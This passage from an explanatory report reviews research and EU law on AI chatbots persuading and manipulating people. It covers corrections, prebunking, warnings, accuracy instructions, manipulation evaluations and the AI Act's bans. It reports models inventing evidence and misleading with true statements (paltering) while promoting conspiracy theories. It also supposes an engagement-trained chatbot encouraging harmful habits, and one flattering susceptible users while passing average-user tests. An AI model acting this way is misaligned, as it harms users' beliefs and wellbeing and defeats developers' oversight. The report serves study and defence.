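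In those first two conversations, participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the measurements. Across all four conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards its position when it had them. People moved at least one point in its direction in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without them.

These differences are large, but the study cannot show whether the measurements caused them. Whenever the chatbot received the data, it also received instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. It asked fewer questions in these conversations, which may have made it sound more certain. Giving the chatbot the same instructions with another person's heart rate would have separated the effect of the data from that of the change in style. The sample was also very small, and the researchers measured opinions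 only immediately after each conversation.

No study from 2026 appears to have tested the whole process of finding a bias in a person's behavioural record, exploiting it in a message and producing a lasting belief, although a less prominent study may have done so. Researchers could test this by having the same chatbot promote a harmless false claim with either no record, the participant's own record or a stranger's record, then asking participants about the claim several weeks later. If the participant's own record made no difference, an operator would have little reason to collect it for this purpose.

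## Protection for the person, in the system and in law

Different kinds of influence need different defences. Correcting false claims can refute them, but a chatbot can also mislead someone with true claims, which leaves nothing to refute. People can defend themselves only against influence they notice, so much of the protection has to come from the design of AI systems and from the law.

### Corrections

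Correcting a repeated falsehood rarely removes all of its influence. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Suppose someone hears that paint in a cupboard caused a warehouse fire, and later hears that the cupboard was empty. Unless they also learn what did start the fire, the paint is still the only explanation they have. Corrections therefore tend to work better when they explain why the claim was wrong.

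*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested corrections and warnings on articles that ChatGPT had written in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. The first experiment randomly assigned 603 Americans to six groups. One group read an unrelated article, and the other five read the misleading article, attributed to either a human author or ChatGPT. Three of the ChatGPT groups also saw an extra text: a passage praising AI, a passage explaining that AI can be biased and invent facts, or ChatGPT's own disclaimer that it can make mistakes. Everyone then rated their agreement with seven statements, such as that lower taxes on corporations would benefit all of society.

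The article influenced people's answers whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. The passage about AI's faults made people trust AI less in general, but neither it nor the disclaimer detectably weakened the article's influence. Readers who distrusted ChatGPT still had to work out what was wrong with its arguments, and many probably knew too little economics to do so. Warnings about biased writing assistants may have failed for a similar reason.

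The second experiment used a new article with invented experts and statistics. Some of the 620 participants read a longer warning about AI beforehand, some read a 77-word correction afterwards, and some read both. The correction said that fact-checkers had found the arguments misleading, and listed the main criticisms of the theory. It significantly reduced the article's influence (d = 0.36). The warning's effect was smaller and not significant (d = 0.25). The two effects did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that correcting people works better than warning them.

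Only the people who received both gave answers that did not differ significantly from the control group's. The researchers conclude that the combination eliminated the article's influence, but a small remaining influence could easily have escaped detection. The correction also contained arguments against trickle-down economics, and these may have reduced people's agreement with the theory. Asking people whether they still believed the invented statistics would have shown whether they had discarded the false claims.

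Corrections also require someone to know what each person heard. A newspaper can correct an article for all its readers, but a chatbot may tell a million users slightly different things in private. A correction is even less likely to help with a false memory, because a person who remembers seeing something has no reason to connect it with a chatbot's mistake.

### Refuting a rumour in advance

An advance refutation describes a false claim and explains what is wrong with it before people encounter it in full. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 5,432 registered US voters shortly before the 2024 presidential election. An AI system wrote refutations of rumours about outdated electoral rolls or voting by non-citizens, which some participants received as an article or in a conversation with a chatbot. A control group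 received neutral AI-written material on other aspects of voting. Everyone then read published articles that made the false claims.

At the start, people's confidence in the rumours averaged about 4.7 on a scale from 0 to 10. Reading the false articles raised it by 0.19 points in the control group. It fell by 0.13 among people who had received a refutation, a difference of 0.32 between the groups. The difference was still 0.20 when the researchers questioned people again after the election. The effect was small but enough to offset the influence of the false articles.

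Confidence in related rumours that the refutation had not covered fell by more, about 0.48 points. Linegar and colleagues interpret this as broader resistance to misinformation, but it could also be a general increase in doubt. The experiment did not measure whether people also became more doubtful of true reports of problems with an election, which would be a less welcome effect.

The article and the chatbot worked about equally well against the rumours. Only 624 people were in the article groups, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but it gives no reason to pay for a chatbot conversation when a page of text is cheaper. The method suits rumours that officials can predict, such as claims that dead people vote, but not claims that a chatbot invents mid-conversation, because nobody can prepare a specific refutation of those in advance.

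### Warnings about a chatbot's bias

Warnings can have more effect when they appeal to political loyalties. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant had a three-round conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the view most academic economists hold.

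Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the party they opposed. A stronger version added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale in the control group, 0.93 after the milder warning and 0.86 after the stronger one. The stronger warning therefore reduced the chatbot's influence by 28% (confidence interval 16% to 40%).

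In the transcripts, people who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, which suggests that it worked by prompting active resistance. The researchers found little evidence that people lost interest or simply dismissed the chatbot. Such resistance might help against a manipulative chatbot, but this one was telling the truth as economists see it. Among people who had firmly held a misconception, 34.4% of the control group reversed their view, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the stronger warning.

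An invented example shows the cost of warning people about a source that is mostly honest. Suppose nine out of ten conversations with a chatbot move a user one step towards the truth, and the tenth moves them one step away. The total is eight steps towards the truth. A warning that weakens every conversation by 28% reduces it to

0.72 × (9 − 1) = 5.76 steps.

The user ends up less accurate than without the warning. If the steps are equally large, such a warning helps only when more than half of the conversations are misleading. A warning that appeared only beside misleading claims would avoid this problem, but someone would first have to identify those claims.

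### Instructing a model to be accurate

Protections built into the system do not depend on the user's vigilance. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for or against it. Participants rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

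The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. The fourth used newer models from four developers, and the models were allowed to invent evidence. In all four experiments, another AI system with internet access rated the accuracy of the chatbot's claims.

| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
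| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made no significant difference to how well GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories. A simple instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments reduced the chatbot's success in promoting them by roughly two thirds, but did not significantly weaken its arguments against them.

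An operator who wants to mislead people will not add such an instruction, so the protection would have to be part of the model. The fourth experiment suggests this is possible. GPT-5.2 promoted the theory as instructed in only 21.4% of conversations and argued against it in most of the others. People's belief fell by 14 points on average, even though the researchers had told the model to raise it. All four developers have since released newer models, so these results are a poor guide to how their current products compare.

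The instruction to be accurate worked in two ways. In 14.8% of conversations, GPT-4o did not argue for the theory, often because it began listing facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, so it must have risen by about 7.8 points in the rest to produce the overall average of 4.6. The instruction therefore made GPT-4o about a third less persuasive when it argued for a conspiracy theory, and the rest of the reduction came from the conversations in which it changed sides. This division is approximate, because GPT-4o may have changed sides mainly on the theories that were hardest to defend.

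Mostly true statements produced the remaining 7.8 points. In the earlier experiments, too, belief rose by more than 10 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. A chatbot can describe a real government cover-up, mention that officials refused to comment on a different matter, and leave the user to connect the two. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or using true statements to mislead. An instruction to be accurate cannot prevent it because each statement is accurate and the chatbot misleads by what it leaves out.

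A developer could also instruct a model to include the most important facts against its conclusion, but checking whether it had done so would be as hard as judging whether a historical summary is fair. The instruction would also not suit a user who had knowingly asked for the strongest case for one side.

People's reactions to the chatbot did not protect them from its influence. In the first experiment, people whose chatbot promoted a theory rated its arguments as stronger and more informative than people whose chatbot argued against one. Their trust in AI also rose more. Across all four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to influence in either direction, while frequent users and more educated people were somewhat harder to influence. Political identity made no reliable difference.

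Corrections worked better here than in most research on the continued influence effect. In the first experiment, a second conversation that refuted the false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below its starting level. But this correction came immediately, addressed each claim individually, and included a disclosure that the chatbot had deceived people. The operator of a manipulative product would not send its users such a message.

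People were also more careful about what they would publish than about what they believed. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. When the chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for it, the share rose by less than nine points, and the rise was not statistically significant. Fear of embarrassment may limit how far a false belief spreads, though participants only stated their intentions and did not post anything.

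### Penalising changes in the user

An instruction about individual statements does not address a system that learns to change its users gradually. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed a different approach in their 2022 paper *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They train a model on records of how people used earlier recommenders, and use it to predict how users' preferences would change under a new one. The developer then compares this prediction with a change considered safe, such as the way preferences would develop without the system's interference. In simplified form, the new recommender has the goal

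maximise expected engagement − λ × predicted distance from the safe change,

where λ sets how heavily the developer penalises influence.

In an invented example, one recommender has an engagement score of 100 and exceeds the safe change in preferences by 30 units. Another scores 90 and exceeds it by 5. If λ is 0.5, the totals are 85 and 87.5, so the developer picks the second system. If λ is 0.3, the totals are 91 and 88.5, so the developer picks the first, more manipulative one. The formula does not determine what λ should be.

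The developer makes the prediction with a kind of learner model, used here to avoid unwanted changes. In simulations, the penalised recommenders avoided manipulative behaviour and still generated engagement. Real users are harder to predict, and a model trained on old recommenders may be poor at predicting the effects of forms of influence that none of them used.

It is also difficult to decide which change counts as safe. Without interference, someone may become more extreme because of their friends, or never discover music they would have loved. The penalty would also apply to good and bad influence equally. Standard GPT-4o, for example, moved belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points in either direction, so a penalty on the size of the change would have discouraged refuting them as much as promoting them. Where the truth is known, a developer can limit the penalty to movement away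 from it. For tastes and political values, the problem Carroll's later work found in every definition it compared remains unsolved.

### What developers' tests measure

Developers have also begun to test models for manipulation. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the capabilities that would require extra safeguards. The company is concerned that someone could misuse a powerful model to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

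The laboratory's researchers followed this in 2026 with *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which reports experiments with about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain and India. The experiments measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and, separately, whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. The model used such tactics when prompted to, but using them more often did not consistently make it more successful at changing beliefs or behaviour. Results also differed between countries and between topics such as finance and health, so a model that seems harmless in one setting may be harmful in another.

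The experiments on conspiracy theories show the same gap between trying to persuade and succeeding. Standard GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 both attempted to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, but Claude raised belief by about twice as many points. A test that counted only attempts would have rated the two models as equally dangerous. The comparison is rough, because the models talked to different samples of people at different times.

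A developer needs to measure both how often a model tries to manipulate users and how often it succeeds. Suppose one model tries in 20% of conversations and succeeds in 5% of those attempts, while another tries in only 2% but succeeds 60% of the time. The first misleads users in 1% of conversations and the second in 1.2%. Counting attempts is much cheaper because another model can read the transcripts, whereas measuring success requires people, a comparison group and ideally a second questionnaire some weeks later.

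Most of these tests instruct the model to manipulate someone, so they measure what a malicious operator could do with it. A chatbot that learned from user ratings to flatter a susceptible minority might pass, because it would behave well with an average test user. To detect this, a developer would have to test the model without telling it to manipulate anyone, include users with different weaknesses, and examine the worst results as well as the average.

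### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Developers can choose whether to use any of these safeguards. In the European Union, Article 5 of the AI Act bans two kinds of harmful influence. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and each case requires its own assessment. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain both bans in detail but are not binding.

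Article 5(1)(a) applies only if four conditions all hold. The first, which is easy to meet, is that someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. The ban therefore covers both the companies that develop AI systems and those that deploy them.

The system must also use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The law names subliminal techniques first, although the evidence for them is weak. Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann's *Regulating AI*, a paper on an earlier draft of the law, found no concrete evidence that AI had used them on anyone. In the most famous demonstration, an advertiser reportedly raised popcorn sales in 1957 by flashing messages on a cinema screen for 1/3000 of a second, but researchers have often questioned whether the result was genuine.

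The other two categories cover much more. According to the guidelines, manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or a person's situation, while deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The European Commission also cites a consumer-law ruling that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a person's decision. The ban could therefore apply to the selective use of true statements, which an instruction to be accurate cannot prevent.

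The guidelines do not require anyone to have intended the manipulation, even though the ban uses the word "purposefully". A system can fall under the ban because it learned manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people gave high ratings to responses that used them during training. Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the developer took appropriate steps to prevent likely harm.

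The third condition is that the technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. This means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision and leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Authorities normally judge this by the average member of the affected group, but can consider a particular individual if the manipulation was personalised. The guidelines mention the formation of opinions and beliefs, but a changed belief that leads to no decision would not be enough to meet the condition.

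Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so. The main kinds of harm are physical, psychological and financial. Authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

### Two test cases

The writing-assistant experiments and the research on user approval provide two cases. In the first, a company secretly instructs a writing assistant to argue for one side of a political question. In the second, a company trains a chatbot to keep people engaged, and the chatbot learns to encourage harmful habits, though nobody intended it to.

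| Condition | Biased writing assistant | Engagement-trained chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| AI system on the market or in use | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably, because the company hid the slant | Probably, unless the behaviour was incidental and the company had tried to prevent it |
| Distorted decision | Uncertain, because the experiments measured opinions | Likely for users who act on the encouragement |
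| Significant harm | Unlikely if the topic is standardised testing | Likely if users damage their health or finances |

The ban would probably not cover the deliberate manipulation, though it might cover the unintended kind. A half-point shift in people's opinions about school tests causes no physical, psychological or financial harm, even if it affects millions of people. Under the guidelines, individual harms can combine with wider damage to society, but damage to public debate is not enough on its own. The assistant would be more likely to break the law if it steered people towards a ruinous investment or an unsafe medical treatment.

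The guidelines describe a case close to that of the chatbot, in which a well-being chatbot encourages some users to exercise excessively without rest or water. They conclude that the ban would apply even if the provider had not intended this. The company's best defence would be that it could not have foreseen the behaviour or had taken reasonable steps against it. The first defence is harder to sustain because training on user feedback has produced this kind of encouragement in published experiments. The second would depend on what the company had tested, and checking only average satisfaction would be weak evidence of reasonable steps.

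Authorities would still have to link the technique to the harm. A user who stops taking medicine after a conversation may have already decided to stop, and the guidelines exclude harm from outside causes that the company could not reasonably foresee or control. A randomised comparison with a less agreeable version of the chatbot would provide good evidence, but usually only the company can run one.

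### The ban on exploiting vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Unlike the first ban, it does not require proof that the system appreciably impaired an informed decision. One example in the guidelines is an AI-powered toy that praises children for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects.

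This list of vulnerabilities leaves out many that a learner model could find. Under the guidelines, loneliness and grievances do not count as a specific social situation, although exploiting them could still fall under the first ban. Someone who is easier to persuade late at night, or who trusts any claim that sounds familiar, is not in a protected group either.

Zhong and colleagues record that in 2023 the European Parliament proposed extending the AI Act to cover people's "known or predicted personality traits", but the final text does not include them. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods* had argued for a similar rule, which would treat any measurable psychological difference as a vulnerability once someone measures and exploits it. This definition fits behavioural data well, but it might also cover a shop that recommends adventure holidays to adventurous customers,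 unless the rule kept a strict requirement of harm.

### Enforcement and related laws

National authorities enforce the bans. They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint, which anyone may make. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million. The European Commission says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the penalties are so severe.

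Complaints are an unreliable way to discover hidden influence because people may not notice it as they would an unexpected charge. Most users of the biased writing assistants did not notice any influence. Authorities will probably need to inspect training goals, internal tests and samples of conversations rather than wait for victims to come forward.

Other EU laws fill some of the gaps. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive protects consumers from misleading and aggressive business practices, even when the harm is not significant. The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from using designs that deceive or manipulate their users. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that complying with such laws can help a company show that it complies with the AI Act.

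The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, meant to deal with manipulative design, addictive products and unfair personalisation. In its work programme, the Commission scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and member state governments would then have to agree on a text, so the act gives consumers no additional protection yet.

Limits on profiling restrict the data an operator can use. EU data protection law requires a legal basis for processing personal data, and in 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that Meta needed users' consent to use data from outside its own services for personalised advertising on the scale it did. Stricter rules for online political advertising ban profiling based on sensitive categories of data, and allow other targeting only with data that people have provided themselves and explicitly agreed to share for this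 purpose.

These rules protect privacy, but they may do less to prevent persuasion, because personal information added little to a chatbot's effect in the large British study. A rule against profiling the user would do little to stop an operator from using what it learned from other people's conversations. Such a rule would matter more if records of a person's own responses turned out to make influence much stronger.

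### Advertising and helpful nudges

A ban on every attempt to exploit a mental shortcut would cover most advertising. Brands repeat their names to make them familiar, charities describe one child instead of a million, and shops display an old price beside a new one. Such a ban would also threaten public-health campaigns and cafeterias that put salads at eye level. A company could never be sure which of its messages were legal, and a cautious one might remove useful features as well as harmful ones.

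The AI Act answers this objection mainly by limiting its ban to manipulation that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The guidelines say that advertising is not harmful manipulation in itself, and that personalised adverts are acceptable if they don't use the banned techniques. They also allow a therapeutic chatbot to use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it.

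The requirement also excludes some serious manipulation. Suppose a chatbot tricks a million people into paying €20 each for something they do not want. The total loss is €20 million, but under the guidelines the effect on each person must be significant, and for most people losing €20 is not. Consumer law could still apply. If the chatbot instead wasted twenty hours of each person's time, or moved each person's opinion slightly towards its owner's, it might be difficult to find a law that applies. The critics of the draft therefore wanted the AI Act to recognise harm to people's time and autonomy.

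Lowering the threshold for the ban itself would be clumsy, because a television service could then face the same fines for ending episodes on cliffhangers. A lower threshold could apply to milder legal duties on companies, such as measuring how their chatbots change users' beliefs or offering a version not trained for engagement. Applying these duties to a harmless product would waste some money but would not stop companies from selling it.
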